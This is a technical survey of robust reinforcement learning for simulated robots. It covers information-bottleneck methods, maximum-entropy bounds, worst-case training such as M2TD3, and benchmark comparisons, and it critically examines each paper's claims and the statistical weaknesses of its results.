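In the example above, a policy that reads only the grip acts the same way whatever the colour of the walls, including in a building with a fifth colour. A policy that also reads the colour may have learned a chance association between colour and action, and its response to the new colour is unpredictable.

The argument is less direct when the dynamics change, because a heavier torso does not add irrelevant detail to the observation. But noise in the code makes nearby states hard to tell apart, so the policy has to choose actions that work for all of them. Altered dynamics often lead to states close to those seen in training, which such a policy may already handle. This is a reason to expect some robustness, but it doesn't establish how large a change the policy can tolerate. The designer never specifies a range of masses or an uncertainty set.

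### Raising the price gradually

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to test this idea on changed dynamics. They found that a high penalty at the start of training overwhelms the reward signal, so the policy learns little. They therefore start with a deterministic encoder and no penalty, then raise $\beta$ gradually. The policy first learns the task with full information and then only has to discard what it does not need. Each value of $\beta$ gives a different policy, and they keep the best one.

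The clearest result is on CartPole, where a policy moves a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 point per step, up to 200. In training, the cart's push force ranged from 7 to 13 and the pole length from 0.45 to 0.55. The tests used forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. An ordinary policy failed at pole lengths outside the training range, while the policy with a bottleneck succeeded in almost all the tests. It also scored above 195 in six extreme tests, which combined forces of 80 and 160 with lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8.

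The longest of these poles is about 12 times as long as the longest in training, but it is not necessarily the hardest to balance, because long poles tip over more slowly. The extreme tests also left out the ordinary policy.

The benefit depended strongly on $\beta$. Lu and colleagues counted how many of 20 unseen CartPole settings each policy solved, meaning it scored above 150. The count rose as $\beta$ increased from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and then dropped sharply, as the code lost information the task required. But the appendix gives the best value as $5\times10^{-5}$, which is above that range. Lu and colleagues describe no separate validation environments, so they may have chosen $\beta$ using the test results, which would make the method look better than it is.

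The results on harder robots were more modest.

| Robot | Parameter | Training range | Test range | Result with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Torso density | 750 to 1,000 | 50 to 2,000 | Higher reward at most densities, mainly low ones |
| Humanoid | Scale of mass and joint damping | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.55 | Average reward about 30% higher on unseen settings |

On HalfCheetah, both policies did worse outside the training range than inside it.

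It is unclear whether the policies received the environment's physical parameters as input. Lu and colleagues state that the agent receives them directly, which a real robot usually would not. But their appendix lists only four inputs for CartPole (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and tip velocity), and these do not include the push force or the pole length. If the policies did receive the parameters, the bottleneck may have helped by suppressing an input that took unfamiliar values in the tests.

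A maze experiment in the same paper measures how quickly an agent retrains, whereas the robot policies had to work in new conditions without any further training. The agent trained on three mazes and then continued training on a fourth. With $\beta=0.05$, it reached a mean reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as an agent without a bottleneck, while $\beta=0.0001$ made almost no difference.

Lu and colleagues also warn that a noisy encoder occasionally produces an outlying code that could cause a bad action. They suggest reducing the noise after training, and note that worst-case guarantees would need further work.

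### Paying only for surprises

A robot's successive observations overlap heavily. If the pole leans slightly to the left now, it will probably still lean to the left a fiftieth of a second later. A fixed prior ignores this and charges the full price for each observation. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, instead compress whole sequences of observations. Their method, RPC, replaces the fixed prior with a learned model $m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ that predicts the next code from the current code and action. The policy then maximises a modified reward:

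$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log p(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

The second logarithm penalises the new code, and the first reduces that penalty to the extent that the model predicted the code. Training adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the information within a chosen limit.

Suppose the encoder gives the next code a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence from a standard normal prior is then $3^2/2=4.5$ nats. If the model predicts a mean of 2.9 with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence from that prediction is $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats.

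The information penalty is part of the reward and is larger in states whose successors are hard to predict, so the policy also learns to avoid those states. In a simulated driving task, policies limited to little information overtook fewer cars. In a second task, where overtaking was impossible, they left a larger gap to the car in front. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres, so a policy that stays more than 30 metres back avoids most of the penalty. This caution resembles what robust training aims for, although the algorithm never simulates a crash caused by worn brakes or a wet road.

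Penalising only the information that RPC's model could not predict made compression much more efficient. On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, RPC achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck combined with a recurrent network reached 1,978, and two bottlenecks with fixed priors, one of them based on the method of Lu and colleagues, reached about 530.

### What the guarantees of RPC cover

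One guarantee concerns missing observations. If the sensors fail, the policy can continue with the model's predicted codes. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its expected return without observations is at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

below its return with them. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return of an episode, and $C$ is the total information the policy uses in an episode, measured in nats. For the loss to stay below 10% of $R_{\max}$, $C$ can be at most 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the permitted loss is the whole of $R_{\max}$, and a policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation passes this point at its tenth observation. The dynamics also stay the same in this theorem, so it does not cover a heavier robot.

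A second result concerns new environments. It treats a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each described by $b$ random bits, and bounds the chance that a policy's return in one of them differs from its average by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(|R(\hat M)-R(M)|>\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{C+1}{2b\varepsilon^2-1}.$$

The lemma can't hold as stated, and even if it did, it would cover only environments from the same distribution as before. Suppose one random bit determines whether every action pays 1 or 0, and 99 further random bits have no effect. The average return is 0.5, and the return in each deterministic environment is 0 or 1, so it always differs from the average by 0.5. For a policy that uses no information, with $b=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the formula gives a chance of no more than about 3% that the difference exceeds 0.4, but the true chance is 100%. The lemma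 adapts a theorem about learning from many independent examples, and random bits within one environment can't replace those examples.

### Tests with heavier and more slippery robots

The experimental evidence for RPC is stronger than these two results. When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly removed observations from HalfCheetah and a walking robot, RPC kept more of its return than ordinary policies that used a separately learned model to fill the gaps, and it also did better than the recurrent bottleneck. None of the methods had trained with missing observations.

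They then changed the dynamics of the four-legged Ant. Policies with a small information budget coped better than an uncompressed policy when every body part became heavier or friction decreased. A budget of 0.3 bits per observation made the policy more robust than a budget of 3 bits did, but gave a lower return in normal conditions. They had to use much larger changes than earlier studies, because ordinary reinforcement learning already tolerated the smaller ones.

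In another test on Ant, an adversary displaced the robot's state slightly in the direction that most reduced its expected return. Agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

These tests of changed dynamics compared RPC with an uncompressed policy, not with adversarial training or EPOpt. Eysenbach and colleagues do not claim that compression is the best way to make a policy robust. They describe lower reward on the training task as a limitation that probably cannot be removed.

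### Robustness from randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning encourages random actions by adding the entropy of the action distribution to the reward. This entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the standard algorithm of this kind, soft actor-critic (SAC), is a special case of their objective in which the code is the action itself and the prior is uniform. The actions of a high-entropy policy therefore reveal little about the state.

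*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) connects this bonus to changed dynamics. Consider an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, with rewards that are never negative and are positive in every state the policy visits in training. Let $P$ be the training model and $\tilde P$ a changed one. For a finite problem, the argument gives

$$\log\eta(\pi,\tilde P)\ \ge\ \log T+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\tfrac1T\log r_t+\mathcal H(a_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\Big)\Big]-B(\tilde P),$$

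$$B(\tilde P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde P(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big].$$

$\mathcal H$ is the joint entropy of the action and the next state. The proof expresses the return under $\tilde P$ as a weighted average over training episodes. It then moves the logarithm inside the average, which can only lower the result, and uses the entropy to bound the effect of the weights.

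For every changed model $\tilde P$ with $B(\tilde P)$ within a budget, the return is at least the value obtained by replacing $B$ with that budget in the bound.

- A new failure can be in the set. If a walker never falls in training, $B$ stays finite when falls become possible. A KL ball around the training model would exclude this change.
- Every outcome that occurred in training must remain possible. Otherwise the ratio $P/\tilde P$ is infinite, even if the missing outcome was harmful.
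- A different mass in a deterministic simulator is outside the set, because the next state from training then has zero probability.
- The set depends on the policy, since $B$ is an average over the states that the policy visits in training. The designer cannot simply request protection against masses between 3 and 9.

Suppose a walker takes ten steps on a safe floor, earns 1 per step and always has two equally good actions. On the changed floor, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. Its true return there is 9.56, whether it chooses between the actions by tossing a coin or always takes the same one. The bound, however, guarantees a return of 9.04 for the coin-tossing policy and less than 0.01 for the other. The bound is thus higher for the random policy even when randomness has no effect on robustness.

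The theorem also does not directly justify ordinary SAC, because SAC maximises the plain reward, while the bound uses the logarithm of the reward and includes the entropy of the next state. When states are continuous and the simulator is deterministic, that entropy is minus infinity, so the bound is uninformative.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), similarly connects maximum-entropy RL to robustness against changed rewards. It proves that for any collection of reward functions, there is another reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal for the worst case in the collection. The proof sets this reward to $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy, so finding the reward still requires solving the robust problem, as the paper acknowledges.

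### Cues that training makes redundant

Compression can remove information that a policy will need later. Suppose a robot can detect ice with its camera and with a wheel sensor, and the two always agree in training. Copying both signals into the code adds no information beyond copying one, so an exact mutual-information penalty would be the same for either code. But with a standard normal prior, the penalty treats the coordinates of the code as independent and counts each signal separately. Dropping the wheel sensor roughly halves this penalty without reducing the training reward. If the robot later works at night, the camera fails and the encoder no longer passes on the wheel signal that would have replaced it.

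A narrow training range creates a similar problem. If one way of moving works for every mass in the range, training does not reward the policy for keeping information about mass. Discarding it is efficient as long as the same movement works later, but a much heavier robot might need a different gait, and the policy would lack the information needed to detect when to switch.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports compression but leaves this problem open. It studies policies trained on several tasks and then used on new ones without further training. It defines excess information as the information in the code that does not help to predict the policy's action, and proves that this quantity bounds the generalisation error. In the example with grip and wall colour, a code that copies both has 2 bits of excess information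 if the right action depends only on the grip.

A policy with a small generalisation error can still perform poorly. For example, a code that is the same in every state has no excess information, but a policy that uses it may fail equally in old and new tasks. Similarity between tasks also matters, and the paper proposes measuring it in advance by comparing the tasks' action distributions, rewards and dynamics.

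### Objectives that discard too much

Some methods choose what information to keep by maximising mutual information between parts of the agent's experience. With these methods, as with the penalty above, an encoder may satisfy its objective perfectly and still omit something essential. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues examined three such objectives in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it retains enough information to learn the optimal policy.

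| What the code must help predict | Sufficient for every reward? | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| The next code, given the current code and action | Yes | Unpredictable noise |
| A future code, given only the current code | No | Parts of the state that a single action can reset |
| The action, given the codes before and after it | No | Anything the agent doesn't control |

The counterexample for the second objective has two states in which the same two actions lead to the same two places, but with the actions' roles reversed. If a random policy collects the data, both states have the same distribution over next states. A code can therefore merge them without losing the ability to predict the future from the state alone. The best policy has to take opposite actions in the two states, so merging them lowers the optimal return from 1 to 0.5.

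Rakelly and colleagues confirmed both failures in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random transitions, froze it, and then trained a policy with SAC. The third objective captured the fruit's position poorly because the agent does not control the fruit. The policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a version where the paddle has a gripper that must be open, the second objective lost the gripper's state, which could be decoded no better than chance. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gaps.

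The third objective can still fail even if the code must also predict the current reward, since two states with the same reward can need different actions. The first objective is safe but compresses little, because it keeps every predictable detail, even those the task doesn't need. Its guarantee also holds only while the dynamics stay the same.

The same limit applies to newer work on how much a code may merge. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, bounds the error in the estimated optimal values by

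$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and transitions. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an abstraction error of 0.1, the values may be wrong by up to 1 even after perfect learning. Rosas therefore begins with a coarse code and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. Lu and colleagues do the reverse, beginning with full information and then removing it.

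On small tabular problems, this method performed nearly optimally with heavily compressed states and actions. But it measures how much states differ under the training dynamics, so two floor tiles that behave alike in training can share a code. The bound does not cover an environment where only one of those tiles freezes.

### A bottleneck on the inferred environment

Instead of compressing the current state, a method can compress its estimate of which environment it is in. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, do this with an algorithm called BCPO. An encoder reads a window of ten steps, including states, actions and rewards, and produces a code. The policy receives this code together with the full current state. The encoder minimises

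$$\beta\,I(Z;O)-I(Z;C),$$

where $O$ is the window and $C$ is the hidden environment, such as a particular body mass. The second term rewards the code for identifying the environment, which reduces the risk of discarding the mass merely because one gait worked throughout training. Training therefore requires knowing which windows came from the same environment.

Gu and colleagues tested BCPO on six simulated robots. They scaled the physical parameters by 0.75 to 2 in training and by 0.5 to 2.5 in testing, so more than 60% of the test range lay inside the training range. The table compares BCPO with domain randomisation and with a policy that receives the same history without a bottleneck. Each figure is the mean return over five training runs.

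| Robot | BCPO | History without a bottleneck | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker2d | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,450 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 | 1,685 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 | 2,018 |

The paper describes BCPO as dominant on five of the six tasks, but in its results table BCPO comes first on only three and loses to both alternatives on the other three. Its lead over domain randomisation is clear on HalfCheetah, uncertain on Ant and small on Humanoid. Compression seems to help most when the history is long and has many dimensions, as on Ant and Humanoid. BCPO also uses a training curriculum and a separate objective for the encoder, so these results do not isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

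A separate experiment varied only $\beta$. Raising it during training gave a better result than any of three fixed values, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found. A low value at first let the policy learn quickly, and a high value later improved its final return.

Gu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the harm from lost information, but it does not hold in general. Under this bound, discarding $\varepsilon$ bits about which of $N$ environments the agent is in raises the error rate of the best guess by at least $\varepsilon/\log N$. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the best guess is right with a probability of 60% after half of the observations and 90% after the rest. A code that records only the guess discards about 0.09 bits, but the guess is still right 75% of the time. The lost bits may still matter for control, because a robot that is only 60% sure might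 do better to move cautiously.

### Predictable actions with full information

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that limiting what a policy observes reduces performance too much. Its method, TERL, leaves the state information unrestricted and makes the actions more predictable instead. A network predicts each action from the previous action and the codes before and after the current one. The policy receives a small bonus when the prediction is good, which favours regular, repeating gaits.

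The experiments compared TERL with SAC and with the researchers' own implementation of RPC, using 20 training runs per task. The table shows mean scores under normal conditions.

| Task | RPC | SAC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walking | 26 | 85 | 137 |
| Hopper, standing | 568 | 683 | 920 |
| Walker, walking | 940 | 962 | 972 |
| Cheetah, running | 772 | 811 | 842 |
| Humanoid, walking | 53 | 317 | 479 |
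| Quadruped, walking | 842 | 738 | 918 |

RPC scored below SAC on five of the six tasks. The original RPC code, also run for this comparison, scored below SAC on all six. The next table shows what percentage of its normal score each method kept when the robots' mass changed.

| Mass relative to training | RPC | SAC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| 0.75 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
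| 1.25 | 95.7 | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| 1.5 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 80.3 |

RPC lost a smaller share of its score than SAC at every mass, but the difference was only 1 to 6 percentage points. Comparing percentages also favours weak policies, because a robot that barely walks has little score to lose. On the humanoid walking task, RPC would score less than SAC even if RPC kept its whole score and SAC lost four fifths of its own.

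TERL had the highest normal scores and kept the largest share of them at every mass. It is built on SAC, so its objective still includes the bonus for random actions, alongside a much smaller one for predictable actions. The two bonuses have opposing effects, and the maximum-entropy bound accounts only for the first.

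## How the methods compare when tested side by side

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on robots and parameter ranges they chose, so the scores are hard to combine. For example, MRPO's scores on Walker2d differed widely between two papers. A fair comparison needs shared tasks and a shared measure of robustness.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers usually test a policy on a grid of environment parameters. They choose equally spaced values of each parameter, run the policy for several episodes at each combination and report the mean or the lowest result.

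A coarse grid can miss a narrow region of failure. Suppose a hopper returns 2,500 at every torso mass from 3 to 9, except between 5.1 and 5.5, where it falls and returns 300. Ten equally spaced masses are 0.67 apart. The nearest ones to this region are 5 and 5.67, so the test gives a worst-case return of 2,500. With 19 masses the spacing is 0.33, and the test at 5.33 reveals the fall. Ten masses drawn at random would miss the region about half the time.

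Finer grids soon require too many environments to test. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 environments and ten give 10 billion. The alternative is to search for the worst environment. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduces IWOCS, a training method that does this with CMA-ES, which tries a batch of parameter values and then shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest returns. CMA-ES can handle more parameters than a grid, but it works best when returns fall gradually towards the worst environment. In the hopper example, the return stays at 2,500 up to the edge of the failure region, so a search would find the region only by luck.

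Noise has the opposite effect and makes the minimum look too low. Suppose a policy's mean return is 2,500 in every environment, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. With 5 episodes in each of 1,000 environments, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be around 1,775, even though all the environments are equally hard. With 30 episodes in each, it will be around 2,200.

The mean return over the worst tenth of environments is less noisy than the minimum, but it can hide rare failures. If a policy's return is 0 in 1% of environments and 2,500 in the rest, its overall mean is 2,475, its worst-tenth mean is 2,250 and its minimum is 0.

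Researchers also have to specify whether the test environments lie inside the training range. In-range tests measure how well a method achieved its own objective, while out-of-range tests measure whether the result holds beyond that range. Lee recommends testing nominal performance as well as performance under parameter values, sensor conditions and delays that were left out of training. It also matters whether the parameters stay fixed within an episode.

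### M2TD3 and its rivals on 19 tasks

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) made one of the broader early comparisons in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. Their own method, M2TD3, builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. In TD3, one network (the critic) estimates action values, and another (the actor), a deterministic policy, learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

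M2TD3 gives the critic the physical parameters $p$ as an extra input and keeps five candidates $p_1,\dots,p_5$ for the worst parameter value. For a batch of $M$ recorded states, training solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{k=1,\dots,5}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M Q\big(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i),p_k\big).$$

At each update, the algorithm finds the candidate with the lowest estimated value. It then adjusts the policy's weights to raise that value while moving the candidate to lower it. If two candidates come too close together, or one is rarely the worst, the algorithm draws a replacement at random. Training episodes use parameters from the whole range at first and later concentrate on values near the candidates. The policy never receives $p$.

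Using several candidates for the worst parameter value helps because that value can jump from one end of the range to the other during training. On a pendulum task, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

The 19 tasks use six environments from the MuJoCo simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, an inverted pendulum and a humanoid that has to stand up. One to three parameters vary in each task, mostly masses and friction. The ranges are wide. Ant's torso mass, for example, is nominally 0.33 but varies from 0.1 to 3. Tanabe and colleagues trained each method ten times per task and tested it on a grid of ten values per parameter, with 30 episodes at each point. Parameters stayed fixed within an episode.

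The main baselines were domain randomisation, an adapted version of RARL, and M3DDPG, which comes from research on multi-agent games and assumes that the adversary can change the parameters at every step. Tanabe and colleagues also tested SoftM2TD3, which trains on a weighted average of the five candidates instead of only the worst. The table shows eight of the tasks, the last two of which use narrower friction ranges. "Plain" means TD3 trained at the nominal parameters.

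| Task | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomisation, worst case | Plain, worst case | M2TD3, average | Domain randomisation, average | Plain, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 1,590 | 5,440 | 6,320 | 2,280 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 parameters | 2,610 | 2,120 | −530 | 4,350 | 5,790 | 2,630 |
| Hopper, 1 parameter | 621 | 528 | 400 | 2,680 | 2,570 | 2,390 |
| Walker, 3 parameters | 1,940 | 1,320 | 170 | 4,270 | 4,480 | 2,600 |
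| Pendulum, 1 parameter | 822 | 318 | 24 | 966 | 932 | 734 |
| Humanoid, 1 parameter | 93,300 | 96,800 | 85,000 | 108,000 | 112,000 | 103,000 |
| HalfCheetah, narrower range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 30 | 6,000 | 8,110 | 3,730 |
| Hopper, narrower range | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,840 | 2,960 | 3,440 | 2,970 |

M2TD3 or SoftM2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on 16 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomisation led on the other three, the last three in the table. The count of 16 favours the method because it uses the better of two variants on each task. M2TD3 alone beat domain randomisation on 13 tasks, and SoftM2TD3 alone on 15. Some of these differences are also too small to mean much. On the hopper with one parameter, M2TD3 led by 93 points, but the standard error of domain randomisation's score was 255.

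Domain randomisation had the highest average return on 12 tasks, as expected from its objective. M2TD3's average return was much lower than domain randomisation's on HalfCheetah, but no lower on several other tasks, including the pendulum.

On the narrower HalfCheetah task, domain randomisation's worst-case return was higher than M2TD3's average return. M2TD3 therefore fell well short of its objective, because an exact solution to its max-min problem would have had a worst case at least as good as that of any other policy of the same kind. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that max-min training is less stable than training on an average. When performance varies little across the range, a policy trained well on the average can therefore achieve both a higher average and a higher worst-case return.

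### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

A separate group, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), repeated part of this comparison in *RRLS*. The paper presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which covers the same six environments and includes both varying parameters and outside forces. It compares five methods on the three-parameter versions of five tasks. All methods used TD3, five million training steps and ten seeds. One of the methods, NR-MDP, trains against an adversary that perturbs every action.

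The table uses a scale on which plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 for each task and measure.

| Measure | Domain randomisation | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| Worst case, HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Worst case, Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Worst case, humanoid | 0.04 | 0.44 | −2.22 |
| Worst case, Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Worst case, mean of five tasks | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
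| Average return, mean of five tasks | 1.68 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 again had the best worst case on four of the five tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, where its deficit was well within the variation between runs. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally stable and has little need for worst-case training. On the humanoid, M2TD3's variation between runs was more than three times its lead over plain TD3, so that result is weak evidence for the ranking. Domain randomisation had the best average on all five tasks. RARL had a better worst case than plain TD3 on every task but a lower average on three.

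When RARL and NR-MDP policies were also tested against the adversaries they had trained with, NR-MDP scored higher on four of the five tasks, including 10,990 compared with RARL's −74 on HalfCheetah. But the table shows that NR-MDP had the lower worst-case score on all five tasks when the physical parameters changed. The two adversaries have different powers, so a high score may only mean that the adversary was weak. A method that does well against its own adversary therefore needs a separate test to support a claim of robustness.

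### Robust-Gymnasium

Robust-Gymnasium, the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, is much broader, with more than 60 tasks ranging from simple control problems to robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents. Its disturbances can be random or adversarial and occur at every step, at intervals or only in testing. In one mode, a language model receives a description of the task and the current state and reward, then generates a false observation. These false observations reduced PPO's performance on Ant more than uniform random noise did.

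The main experiments do not show whether robust methods beat plain training, because they do not run both on the same task with changed dynamics. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when the dynamics varied than when they stayed fixed, both on Ant (varying gravity and wind) and on Hopper (varying torso and foot lengths). The test did not include a plainly trained policy, so it is unclear whether OMPO reduced the drop in performance.

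In a HalfCheetah test with noisy observations or actions, PPO's performance dropped faster when the noise was present only in testing than when it was also present in training. This supports training with disturbances, but not any particular way of choosing them.

### RobustRLlib

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used the most recent of these suites, RobustRLlib, to compare 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, with five seeds per method. The tasks included locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Half of the conditions were for offline methods.

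The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the others under the mildest changes to the environment and 5.1 points higher under the largest, on a scale where a random policy typically scores 0 and a strong reference policy 100. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

Part of this lead comes from better underlying algorithms. RARL and domain randomisation together scored 9.6 points above the average of all the standard methods, but only 6.6 points above their own base algorithms (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). Offline methods that generate future trajectories with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the same average, but only 2.5 points above their own base algorithms, and the 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference included zero.

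In separate tests on the hopper, domain randomisation built on SAC did best under changed dynamics and delays. Its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10%, but the dynamics tests included motors at 80% of normal strength, motor strength that changed during the episode, and sudden pushes of 60 newtons. Simple randomisation therefore helped well beyond the conditions seen in training.

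ATLA-SA did best under disturbed observations and actions. It trains against an adversary that alters observations, and its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps. It also trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO and one million for the SAC methods. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the adversary, the memory and the extra training.

Tests that measure only returns or task success can also miss unsafe behaviour. In a simulated drawer-opening task, domain randomisation with PPO matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6%, but it never stayed within the safety budget for joint limits, while SPiDR did so in 84% of episodes. This difference is expected, since only SPiDR's training included the budget.

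### Does a wider training range help?

A wider randomisation range covers more test conditions, but the policy still has to learn to perform well across it. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares several algorithms trained with ranges of different widths. In tests near the nominal environment, a narrow range often improved on no randomisation, while wider ranges could reduce the gain. In tests further away, the two widest ranges covered some of the test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well even though the test conditions lay outside its range.

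No type of algorithm consistently benefited more than the others, so the "in range" label, which marks conditions a policy could have encountered in training, does not predict which policy will do best in those conditions.

### Tests on real robots

All the suites and the M2TD3 comparison ran in simulation. Chen and colleagues ran their policy for the battery-insertion task in a simulator too, but they used measurements from a real robot to set the scale of the disturbances. The robot's 83-millisecond delay and its command noise corresponded to the second of four severity levels, so the mildest tests for these two disturbances were easier than reality.

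A policy that performs well in simulation can still fail on a real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without domain randomisation or added noise. In simulation, it survived about as often as the randomised policies and averaged 2.6 metres per second, but strong vibrations made the real bicycle fall immediately.

The simulated test of this policy also left out randomisation and noise, so it could not have exposed the weakness. Because training left out both, the fall does not show which one the policy needed to work on the real bicycle. The result supports disturbing the simulator during training and testing, but it is not a comparison of domain randomisation with worst-case methods.

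The hardware tests of SPiDR described earlier compared two kinds of robust training, but they focused on safety costs. None of the comparisons in this section ran M2TD3, RARL or EPOpt on a physical robot, so they show M2TD3's lead in worst-case return only in simulation.

### Why the rankings are uncertain

The choice of base algorithm can matter as much as the robust method. Tanabe and colleagues also built a version of their method, M2TD3, on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. The DDPG version had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on only 7 of the 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3. Domain randomisation used TD3 both times, so a reader who saw only the DDPG results would have concluded that max-min training did worse than domain randomisation.

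RARL's results vary even more. It beat plain TRPO in the original experiments by Pinto and colleagues, and improved on TD3's worst case in all five tasks of the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. In the M2TD3 study, it scored lower than plain TD3 in the worst case on 16 of 19 tasks. But that version used DDPG, and its adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces. A version that used TRPO, as in the original, also did badly. Researchers have good reason to adapt rival methods to a common task, but an adapted method may need new settings, and researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method.

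Another weakness is the small number of training runs. Ten runs per method left large uncertainties in the humanoid results, and RobustRLlib used only five, or three for its most advanced robots. Giving methods equal numbers of training steps also does not give them equal computing time. On Walker2d, two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while one million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

Many of the methods in earlier sections have also not been tested against each other in these comparisons. None of the four includes EPOpt or MRPO, and RobustRLlib leaves out M2TD3. The RAPO paper does compare its method with EPOpt and RARL, but only in its own experiments.

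None of the four includes an information-bottleneck method either. Robust-Gymnasium includes the closest method, DBC, which learns a representation that merges states with similar rewards and dynamics. DBC was less robust than RSC, which trains on rewritten versions of past experience, in tasks where a door's position changed together with its handle height, or an object's position with its colour. These tasks tested robustness to misleading correlations in the scene, not to changes in mass or friction.

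The bottleneck papers described earlier did not compare their methods with one that optimises the worst case, so they provide no direct evidence on whether compression or worst-case training protects better against a heavier robot. A useful test would use the same base algorithm, such as SAC, and the same computing time for both methods, and evaluate them on the same robot masses, including some outside the training range.
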